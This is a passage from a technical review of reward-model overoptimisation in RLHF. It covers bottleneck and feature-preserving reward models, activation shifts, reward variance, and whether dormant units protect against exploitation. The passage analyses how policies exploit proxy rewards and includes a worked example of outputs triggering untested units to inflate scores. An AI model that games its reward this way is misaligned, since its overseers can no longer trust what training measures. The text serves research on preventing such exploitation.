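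One possible reason is that a mathematical solution can depend on a single sign in one line, and the bottleneck penalizes keeping such details. Tuning is another possible reason, since InfoRM was a rival method in this study and a penalty that suits dialogue may be too strong for mathematics. InfoRM still seemed better than an ordinary reward model in dialogue, because an AI judge preferred CausalRM's policy to InfoRM's by a smaller margin (45.5% to 16.9%) than to the ordinary model's (54.8% to 12.1%).

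CausalRM also uses a bottleneck, but it splits the description in two. One part is meant to hold the causes of human preference, and the score depends only on that part. The other is meant to hold irrelevant properties such as length. Training combines several pressures:

- The causal part must predict people's choices, and it pays a bottleneck penalty for the information it holds.
- A decoder must be able to rebuild the network's original activations from both parts together.
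- An extra network tries to predict people's choices from the irrelevant part, and training changes that part so that the prediction fails.

The last pressure may work against the purpose of the method. If length predicts people's choices, the extra network will detect it in the irrelevant part, and training will remove it from there. Length can then be represented only in the part that determines the score. The loss therefore separates predictive features from unpredictive ones, rather than causes from coincidences.

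A misleading cue affected CausalRM less than this argument suggests. Yang, Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. When only one answer in a pair had the phrase, that answer was preferred 94% of the time. They tested the reward models on pairs where the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected answers. Compared with training on clean data, accuracy fell by 11.4 points for the ordinary reward model, 4.0 for InfoRM and 1.7 for CausalRM.

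### Keeping features instead of discarding them

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, took the opposite approach. A reward model's scoring layer starts with random weights, and training it can distort useful features that the network learned in pretraining. Their method, GRM, keeps the original text-generating layer beside the scoring layer. Both use the same activations, and training combines two losses:

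$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(y_c\mid x)\big)$$

The text loss is low when the model still gives the preferred answer $y_c$ a high probability. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, this loss has little weight, but the activations must still be good enough to generate text. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.1 lowered accuracy on unfamiliar comparisons.

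The table shows the accuracy of 2-billion-parameter reward models on HHH-Alignment, a test whose comparisons differ from the training data. In the frozen version, training updates only the scoring layers.

| Training comparisons | Frozen features | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with the text loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 68.8% | 65.1% | 71.9% |
| 40,000 | 68.6% | 70.3% | 78.7% |
| 400,000 | 66.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% |

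With 8,000 comparisons, ordinary fine-tuning did worse than freezing the pretrained features, as expected if fine-tuning distorts them. But the two methods performed about equally on another unfamiliar test, MT-Bench, so the evidence for distortion is limited. With more data, fine-tuning did better than freezing. Training with the text loss gave the best results throughout.

GRM also performed better than ordinary reward models under optimisation. In best-of-n with up to 405 samples, the 7-billion-parameter GRM reached a gold reward of about 1.5, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary reward model. Under PPO without a KL penalty, the gold reward began to fall early with ordinary reward models but kept rising with GRM. When GPT-4o compared the policies on 100 prompts, it preferred GRM's policy 68 to 27 with 2-billion-parameter reward models and 73 to 21 with 7-billion-parameter ones.

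The gold model and the 7-billion-parameter proxies all came from Mistral 7B. Preserving Mistral's features could therefore make a proxy share the gold model's errors as well as its correct judgements. The smaller proxies came from a different family, Gemma, and GRM also helped with those.

The larger model gained more from GRM when data were scarce. With 40,000 comparisons, GRM with a linear scoring layer raised accuracy on RewardBench from 64.5% to 69.5% for the 2-billion-parameter model and from 68.2% to 78.3% for the larger one. With 400,000 comparisons, both gained about 3 points. The larger model may have gained more because it had more pretrained knowledge to lose, but the two models also come from different families.

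Those experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. "Low-rank" describes the change in the weights, not the effective rank of the activations. Yang, Ding and colleagues also used GRM while training all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a larger dataset. That model scored 87.0%, against 84.7% for an ordinary reward model with the same base and data. GRM thus helped with both kinds of fine-tuning, but the base models and datasets differed too much to show which kind distorts features more.

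Preserving features and discarding information can both help because the text loss affects which features the network keeps, while the bottleneck affects which of them the score can use. For example, ordinary fine-tuning may overwrite a feature that detects unsupported citations if it matters in only a few comparisons, and the text loss discourages this. The network will also keep formatting features because writing requires them, but a bottleneck can stop those from affecting the score.

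### Shifts that a ranking loss ignores

Both methods also restrain a kind of change that does not affect the ranking loss. Suppose a reward model computes its score as $w\cdot h$, a weighted sum of the activations $h$. If training adds the same vector $b$ to the activations for every output, every score changes by $w\cdot b$. The ranking loss stays the same because it depends only on differences between scores.

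Such shifts can become very large. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) studied language models trained to give preferred answers a higher average log-probability per token than rejected ones. During training, the final activations for preferred and rejected answers moved in nearly the same direction. In four runs, the shared shift alone lowered the scores of both kinds of answer by 15 to 65 nats per token but changed the gap between them by only 0.2 to 2.7.

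One of these models, based on Llama 2, picked the best answer in 99.5% of held-out lists, but 96% of the texts it generated were degenerate, mostly endless repetitions of one meaningless token. Li and colleagues found that adding the shift to an untrained copy caused the same collapse, while adding random shifts of equal length did not. Fourteen of 17 base models collapsed when trained with this loss. DPO at its usual settings produced a smaller shift and no collapse.

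The study concerns models that write text, so its results don't transfer directly to reward models. If a reward model's scoring layer is linear, shifting every output's representation by the same amount doesn't change the rankings. But InfoRM and the default GRM have nonlinear scoring layers, where such a shift could push a unit to zero for nearly all outputs and erase a distinction between them. If the training comparisons seldom depend on that distinction, the ranking loss would do little to restore it.

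InfoRM's penalty strongly discourages these shifts. If its descriptions are centred on zero, moving them all by a distance of 10 adds an average of 50 nats per output to the penalty. When $\beta$ is 0.1, this adds 10 to the loss for each pair of outputs. GRM's text loss also discourages large shifts, because they make the predicted text worse, but it may offer weaker protection. When Li and colleagues added a similar loss and trained for three times as long as usual, one token still gained 71% of the probability that other tokens lost, although only 2% of the generated texts were degenerate.

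### What a low effective rank would mean

These experiments compare training methods rather than measured ranks, so they can't show how far effective rank can fall before a reward model becomes easier to exploit. InfoRM's 128 dimensions are only an upper limit on its effective rank, since the penalty may leave many of them containing just noise.

A low rank in the last layer is not necessarily a fault, because a linear scoring layer responds to a single direction. Even a last layer with a rank of 1 could produce perfect scores if that direction tracked quality.

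A shift shared by all activations can also look like a collapse in rank. Suppose activations vary equally along 100 directions, and training adds the same shift to all of them in another direction, ten times as long as an activation's typical distance from the average. The 99% measure by Kumar and colleagues stays at 99, but the entropy measure drops from 100 to 20. Squaring the singular values first makes the 99% measure drop from 99 to 1. The outputs are still as distinguishable as before. Subtracting the average activation before calculating rank avoids this error.

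### Hard to exploit or hard to optimise?

A reward model that gives nearly the same score to every likely output is a poor teacher. Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to one policy's outputs for the same prompt. They proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$(\text{reward variance})^{-1/3}$$

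If the variance is a thousand times lower, the minimum time is ten times as long. This applies to both the true reward and the proxy. Training can be arbitrarily slow even with a reward model that ranks every pair correctly. Doubling every score quadruples the variance, so reward models can only be compared on a common scale.

A reward model with a collapsed representation may therefore look robust only because the policy has learned little from it. The table below gives hypothetical gains since the start of training. Proxy gains are in standard deviations of each reward model's initial scores.

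| Training step | Model A: proxy gain | Model A: gold gain | Model B: proxy gain | Model B: gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 500 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

After 1,000 steps, only the policy trained with A has overoptimised. But at an equal proxy gain of 0.5, the policy trained with A has a higher gold reward (0.4) than the one trained with B (0.3). B was harder to optimise, but the table does not show that it is harder to exploit. Experiments should therefore compare gold reward at equal proxy gain as well as at equal training steps.

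Best-of-n ignores how far apart the scores are, so slow learning can't explain GRM's threefold advantage in gold reward under that method. Slow learning also probably doesn't explain InfoRM's results in dialogue, where the proxy and gold rewards both kept rising.

Some training methods remove the slowness without fixing the reward model. Common versions of GRPO subtract the mean from the scores for each prompt and divide by their standard deviation, which turns scores of 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499 into 1.22, 0 and −1.22. Differences that may be mostly noise then affect the policy as much as large differences would. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, report that reward models often give nearly identical scores to a group of answers, especially late in training, when the answers become more alike.

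Low reward variance at the start doesn't rule out severe exploitation later. Suppose a reward model scores a bad output 1 and everything else 0, and the policy writes that output once in 10,000 attempts. The variance is about 0.0001, so reinforcement learning begins slowly and a short run may show no problem. Yet best-of-10,000 sampling would return the bad output 63% of the time. Once reinforcement learning has made that output 100 times as common, the variance is about 100 times as high, and the policy can learn to exploit the error much faster.

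## Do dormant units protect against exploitation or cause it?

No published study seems to have tested whether dormant units in a reward model protect against exploitation or cause it. Researchers who train game-playing agents usually consider dormant units harmful, because agents with many of them stop learning well. But in an experiment with image generators, reviving dormant units in a critic made overoptimisation worse, which suggests that the dormant units had been limiting it.

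### Why dormant units usually count as damage

Sokar and colleagues studied agents that learn Atari games with DQN, which trains a network to predict the future reward of each possible action. As training went on, more and more units were inactive on every input. *Hadamard Representation* (2024) reports that around 60% of ReLU units became dormant in its agents.

Dormant units seem to arise mainly because an agent's learning targets keep changing. DQN trains the network towards values that depend on the network's own earlier predictions, so the targets move as the network learns. To isolate this effect, Sokar and colleagues trained an image classifier on 10,000 images. With fixed labels, the number of dormant units fell. When they shuffled the labels every 20 passes through the data, the number jumped at each shuffle. Changing inputs seemed to matter less, because dormant units also accumulated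 in agents that learned from a fixed set of recorded games.

By this account, a reward model should develop few dormant units during training because its comparison labels stay the same. A critic is more likely to develop them because the reward it predicts changes whenever the policy does.

The harm shows up when the network has to learn something new. Sokar and colleagues took a network with many dormant units and trained it to imitate a strong agent's network. Its performance got worse, while a freshly initialised network kept improving. They then developed a method called ReDo, which recycles dormant units during training:

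1. Every 1,000 training steps, measure each unit's dormancy score on a small batch of inputs.
2. Select the units that score 0.1 or less.
3. Give these units new random incoming weights.
4. Set their outgoing weights to zero.

The last step matters because it leaves a revived unit with no effect until training gives it one. The agents did worse when the researchers used random outgoing weights instead.

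ReDo helped most when agents trained heavily on the same experience. Across 17 games, an ordinary agent performed worse when it made four times as many updates per game step as usual. With ReDo, an agent updated this often needed a quarter of the game experience to nearly match an agent updated at the usual rate. Widening the network was no substitute, since networks up to four times as wide had a similar percentage of dormant units.

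ReDo doesn't always help. It brought no improvement on simulated walking tasks with networks of the usual size. Liu and colleagues, who proposed the gradient score described earlier, found that ReDo could not restore learning in a more modern agent.

### Overfitting to early experience

The experiment on image generators also drew on a second idea from reinforcement learning, primacy bias. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a tendency of agents to overfit their first experiences and then fail to learn from later ones.

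In an extreme demonstration, an agent collected 100 data points, trained on them for 100,000 updates and then resumed normal training. It never recovered, even after almost a million new steps. A second experiment showed that poor data was not the reason, because a fresh agent that started with a failing agent's recorded experience learned quickly.

Their remedy is to reinitialise the last few layers periodically and keep the recorded experience. On a set of simulated movement tasks, this raised the typical return of one algorithm from 501 to 656 and of another from 569 to 762. Agents did much worse when the researchers periodically erased the recorded experience.

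Primacy bias is a symptom that could have several causes. According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), later research has mostly moved from early overfitting to causes that are easier to measure, such as dead units, growing weights and falling rank.

### Resetting units in an image generator's critic

In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, Zhang and colleagues expected dormant units to make overoptimisation worse and found the reverse. Their policy was Stable Diffusion v1.4, which starts from random noise and turns it into an image in 50 steps. A reward model can score only the finished image, so they trained a critic to predict that score from the unfinished one. The policy's reward at each step is the difference:

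$$\mathcal{T}(x_t,c) = R(x_0,c) - \mathcal{R}_\phi(x_t,c)$$

Here $c$ is the prompt, $x_t$ is the image with $t$ steps left, $R(x_0,c)$ is the finished image's score and $\mathcal{R}_\phi$ is the critic's prediction. If the finished image scores 7 and the critic predicted 6.4, the reward is 0.6. The critic reuses the reward model's encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and adds five trainable layers with 1,024, 128, 64, 16 and 1 units.

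To compare resets, the researchers trained the policy to raise Aesthetic Score, a learned measure of how attractive an image looks, on prompts naming 45 animals. They then scored the images with three other reward models: ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2. If the training reward rises while the other scores fall or stall, the policy is probably exploiting Aesthetic Score. They plotted the other scores against the training reward so that a policy would not look robust just because it learned slowly.

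The experiment compared four conditions, which differed in which of the critic's units were reinitialised every 10 epochs: the dormant units, the active units, all units or none. An epoch is a round of generating images and training on them. A unit counted as dormant if its activation score was 0. The table ranks the conditions from least overoptimisation (1) to most (4).

| | Active units kept | Active units reset |
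|---|---|---|
| Dormant units kept | 2 | 1 |
| Dormant units reset | 4 | 3 |

Resetting dormant units made overoptimisation worse, whether or not the active units were also reset. Resetting active units reduced it, both when the dormant units were reset and when they were left alone. Resetting all the units was worse than resetting none, so the harm from resetting dormant units was larger than the benefit from resetting active ones. Each effect appeared in two comparisons, which makes the result more convincing than a single comparison would be.

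Zhang and colleagues conclude that dormant units act as an "adaptive regularization" against overoptimisation, while active units carry the primacy bias. The share of dormant units rose slowly during ordinary training, and the overlap between current and earlier dormant units stayed at 100%. The researchers infer from this overlap that the regularisation, once learned, continues to affect training. Resetting only the active units reduced overoptimisation more than a KL penalty did.

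### Old or fresh, small or large

The threshold of 0 suggests a simpler explanation. A unit that outputs zero on every input contributes nothing to the critic's prediction, so it can regularise the critic only by leaving it with fewer working units. The 100% overlap adds little, because a ReLU unit that outputs zero on every input receives no gradient and stays that way unless something else changes its inputs. *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that true plasticity loss, a lasting loss of the ability to learn, occurs only in units whose output and gradient are both zero.

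At this threshold, the active units include every unit that does anything. Resetting them erases nearly everything the critic has learned. The four conditions therefore leave four different critics:

- With no resets, an old critic with fewer working units than it started with.
- With dormant units reset, the old critic plus fresh random units.
- With active units reset, a fresh critic that is still missing its dormant units.
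- With all units reset, a fresh critic of full size.

On this reading, overoptimisation was lower with a fresh critic than with an old one, and lower with fewer working units than with more. This would be evidence that lower effective capacity can protect against exploitation, though in a critic rather than a reward model. The reading also implies that units don't need to be chosen by dormancy. A critic built with fewer units and reset completely every 10 epochs should do as well, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

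Their other results only partly fit this reading. Resetting active units significantly raised the percentage of dormant ones, as expected if each reset gives active units another chance to go dormant and rarely reactivates dormant ones. But when the researchers replaced ReLU with leaky ReLU, which lets a small signal through for negative inputs, resetting active units worked even better as judged by PickScore. A leaky ReLU unit's output is almost never exactly zero, so if the threshold stayed at 0, this version reset nearly the whole critic and left it at full size. In that case, neither dormancy nor a smaller critic can explain its success.

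The two kinds of reset also overlap, which the table does not show. Zhang and colleagues reinitialised both the incoming and outgoing weights of each chosen unit, so a weight that connects an active unit to a dormant one in the next layer changes when either unit is reset.

### What random weights do to a critic

Unlike ReDo, this method gives revived units random outgoing weights, so resetting dormant units adds noise to a critic that was working. That noise alone might explain the harm. Repeating the experiment with outgoing weights of zero would test this. If the harm disappeared, the random weights would have caused it, and the units' dormancy would not have been protecting anything.

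To see how noise in a critic could matter, suppose the policy can take two equally likely steps from the same unfinished image. One leads to a final score of 7 and the other to 5. If the critic predicts 6, the rewards are +1 and −1. If it predicts 0, they are +7 and +5. The first step earns 2 points more in both cases, so on average both critics push the policy in the same direction, but the second makes each update much noisier. Noisy updates can move a policy further from its starting point for the same gain in reward, which could lower the other scores.

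Noise can't explain everything, because resetting the active units also gave the critic random weights, and overoptimisation fell.

The same example shows why these results may not carry over to reward models. The critic's prediction cancels out of the policy's updates on average, apart from the effects of clipping, which limits large updates. An image that the critic misjudges doesn't become a lasting target for the policy, because the finished image's score comes from Aesthetic Score, which the resets did not change. By contrast, a reward model that overrates an output keeps overrating it however long training continues.

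### How strong is the evidence?

The configurations that Zhang and colleagues list all use the same random seed, 42, so the ranking of the four conditions could depend partly on chance, particularly if two of the curves lie close together. Nikishin and colleagues tested their resets with at least 10 seeds per task.

The timing of the resets could matter too. *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that the effect of resets depends strongly on the interval between them, and Zhang and colleagues list only one interval, 10 epochs.

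The reward models that judged the images are also imperfect and, like a gold model, may share errors with the proxy, Aesthetic Score. The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) credits the method with "better human-rated outputs", but the original paper reports only automatic scores and sample images.

The result on active units appears to contradict Sokar and colleagues, who found that recycling the most active units made agents' performance collapse. The results probably differ because the networks have different roles. In DQN, the network that predicts rewards also chooses the actions, so erasing its active units erases the agent's skill. Similarly, when Zhang and colleagues reset active units in their policy, it lost what it had learned. Their critic doesn't choose actions, so it can relearn its predictions while the policy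 keeps its skill.

No one seems to have independently replicated the four conditions. *Do Less, Achieve More* (2026) uses the version of the method without resets as a baseline, which provides no evidence about dormant units.

The closest related experiment suggests the opposite. In *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to rewrite prompts so that an image generator would produce more attractive images. A second network, which outputs a single number and helps train the language model, developed more and more dormant units while the rewritten prompts became increasingly alike, a common sign that a policy has come to rely on a few tricks.

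The researchers then reinitialised the last layer of the second network at regular intervals. This lowered the share of dormant units and improved the results:

| Test prompts | Reward without resets | Reward with resets | Diversity without resets | Diversity with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO image captions | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Short prompts by ChatGPT | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

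If dormant units had protected this system, reviving them should have made the prompts more repetitive. But the policy was optimising the reward shown in the table, so the increase could reflect either better images or more exploitation. Resetting a whole layer also changes its active units. The experiment weakens the general claim that dormancy protects against exploitation, but it doesn't directly contradict the result of Zhang and colleagues.

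Evidence about sparse weights is not evidence about dormant units, because pruning a network's weights may leave it with fewer dormant units. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that critics in large dense agents developed more dormant units and that resets helped those agents. Large agents with sparse weights largely avoided the problem and did not benefit from resets.

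### Units that fire only on the policy's new outputs

Dormant units in a reward model could also create exploitable errors. The unit described earlier, for example, responds only to repetitive outputs and is inactive on the human comparisons. The gradient for its outgoing weights is proportional to its activation, so training never corrects its effect on the score. When the policy's outputs activate the unit, the reward changes by an amount that was never fitted to human judgements. No published experiment seems to have tested this hypothesis in a reward model.

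A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 100 silent units feed directly into the score, and their outgoing weights vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02. A unit with an activation of 5 then typically changes the score by only about 0.1. About half the units raise the score, by 0.08 on average. If the policy finds an output that activates those 50 units and none of the others, the score rises by 4 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 4-point lead corresponds to a 98% chance that a person would prefer the output. Real text might never activate so many of the right units together, but optimisation would favour any output that came close.

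Most reward models are transformers, whose units rarely output exactly zero, so training can still slightly adjust a dormant unit's outgoing weights. But those adjustments depend on the unit's weak activations on training text, which may have little to do with what makes it activate strongly.

Research on image classifiers makes the hypothesis plausible. In *Neuron Coverage-Guided Domain Generalization*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2021) compare inactive units to lines of a computer program that never run during testing. A bug in one of those lines stays hidden until an unusual input causes the line to run. Similarly, a classifier may make mistakes when unfamiliar images activate units that were inactive in training. Their method trains the network to activate more units, and they report better accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of image. The method also trains on altered copies of the images and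 makes the network process both versions similarly, so the improvement doesn't prove that inactive units caused the mistakes.

Pruning the silent units could do harm. Tian and colleagues cite earlier work in which pruning made classifiers worse on unfamiliar kinds of image, apparently because some units that are silent on the training data are useful on other data.

Researchers could test the hypothesis by measuring dormancy on two sets of texts, the human comparisons and the optimised policy's outputs:

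1. Keep the reward model fixed, and record each unit's average activation on both sets.
2. Divide both averages by the layer's average on the comparisons. A unit's score then changes only if its own activation does.
3. Select the units that are dormant on the comparisons and active on the policy's outputs.
4. Hold those units at their average activation on the comparisons, and score the policy's outputs again.
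5. Check whether the scores fall mainly for outputs that the gold reward rates as bad.

The table shows three hypothetical units that all look equally idle on the comparisons.

| Unit | Dormancy score on comparisons | Score on policy's outputs | Change in proxy reward when held |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2.1 | −0.8 |
| C | 0 | 1.4 | +0.5 |

Unit A is spare capacity, unit B raises the rewards of the policy's new outputs, and unit C lowers them. A reward model could contain all three kinds, and whether its dormant units protect it overall would depend on the proportions of each. The measurements should include policies at several levels of KL divergence, because a strongly optimised policy has probably avoided outputs that activate units like C.

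The researchers would also need a control, because holding any large group of active units fixed will disturb the scores. They should repeat the test with an equal number of units that are about as active on the policy's outputs but were also active on the comparisons, and compare the results.

Dividing units into dormant and active would miss some cases. A unit's activation may range from 0 to 1 on the training comparisons but reach 10 on the policy's outputs, where its effect is as untested as a dormant unit's. *Neuron Activation Coverage* (2023) proposes a finer measure of how well the training data cover each level of a unit's activation. The paper uses this measure to detect unfamiliar inputs to classifiers, but the same calculation would work for a reward model.

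### Does lost trainability matter when reward models are retrained?

Dormant units could also matter because developers often update reward models. After optimising a policy, they collect new comparisons of its outputs, train the reward model again and repeat the process. A reward model that had lost some of its ability to learn might fail to correct the errors that the previous policy exploited.

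Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied four rounds of this process. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled new pairs of outputs for 1,000 prompts. With most methods, the gold reward rose over the first three rounds and then levelled off, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

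Lost trainability in the reward model can't explain the plateau. The researchers trained a new reward model from the same starting checkpoint in every round, so no damage could carry over from earlier rounds. More likely, the proxy had become so similar to the gold model that there was little room for improvement. The researchers didn't report dormancy in their main results, so the study doesn't show whether a reward model that continued training from its previous weights would have done worse.

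The amount of data mattered more than how old and new reward models were combined. Training on all the comparisons collected so far gave the best results, especially between 50 and 200 nats. At 70 million parameters, averaging the scores or weights of successive reward models did no better than using the latest one. The 160-million-parameter reward models were consistently better than the smaller ones, and the methods that combined several reward models benefited most from the extra size.

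The policies did show something like lost trainability. When the researchers started each round from the previous round's policy, policies that had overoptimised often failed to recover, even with a better reward model. Their average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The researchers attribute this to falling entropy, meaning the policies' outputs had become too uniform for training to find better ones. Restarting from the original policy in each round avoided the problem.

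Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, found a similar rigidity before reinforcement learning began. They trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on worked mathematics solutions for either 2 or 32 passes. After 32 passes, the model's entropy was 0.024, compared with 0.184 after 2, and it gained much less from reinforcement learning. To restore its ability to learn, they moved all the weights part of the way back towards the base model. They then restored the base model's values in the units that contributed most to overconfident predictions.

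Resetting highly active units helped here too. When Zhang and colleagues reset such units to random weights, their policy forgot its skills, but here the units returned to useful pretrained values. Wolf and colleagues reset the whole network this way by starting their reward model from its pretrained checkpoint in each round.

A few rounds of training are probably too little to seriously reduce a reward model's ability to learn. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* trained language models on eight languages in turn, using 40 billion tokens per cycle, and measured how quickly they then learned Vietnamese. A 5-million-parameter model learned it more slowly after the second cycle than after the first. An 83-million-parameter model began to learn it more slowly only after the seventh cycle, and larger models took longer still to decline.

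By comparison, five passes over 46,000 pairs of 500-token outputs is about 230 million tokens, or 0.6% of one cycle. Pretraining is much longer and might reduce a model's ability to learn before reward training starts. The same study found that models lost some of this ability even when the mixture of languages stayed constant, so changing data is not the only cause. But every reward model built from a given checkpoint would share that loss, and retraining would add little to it.
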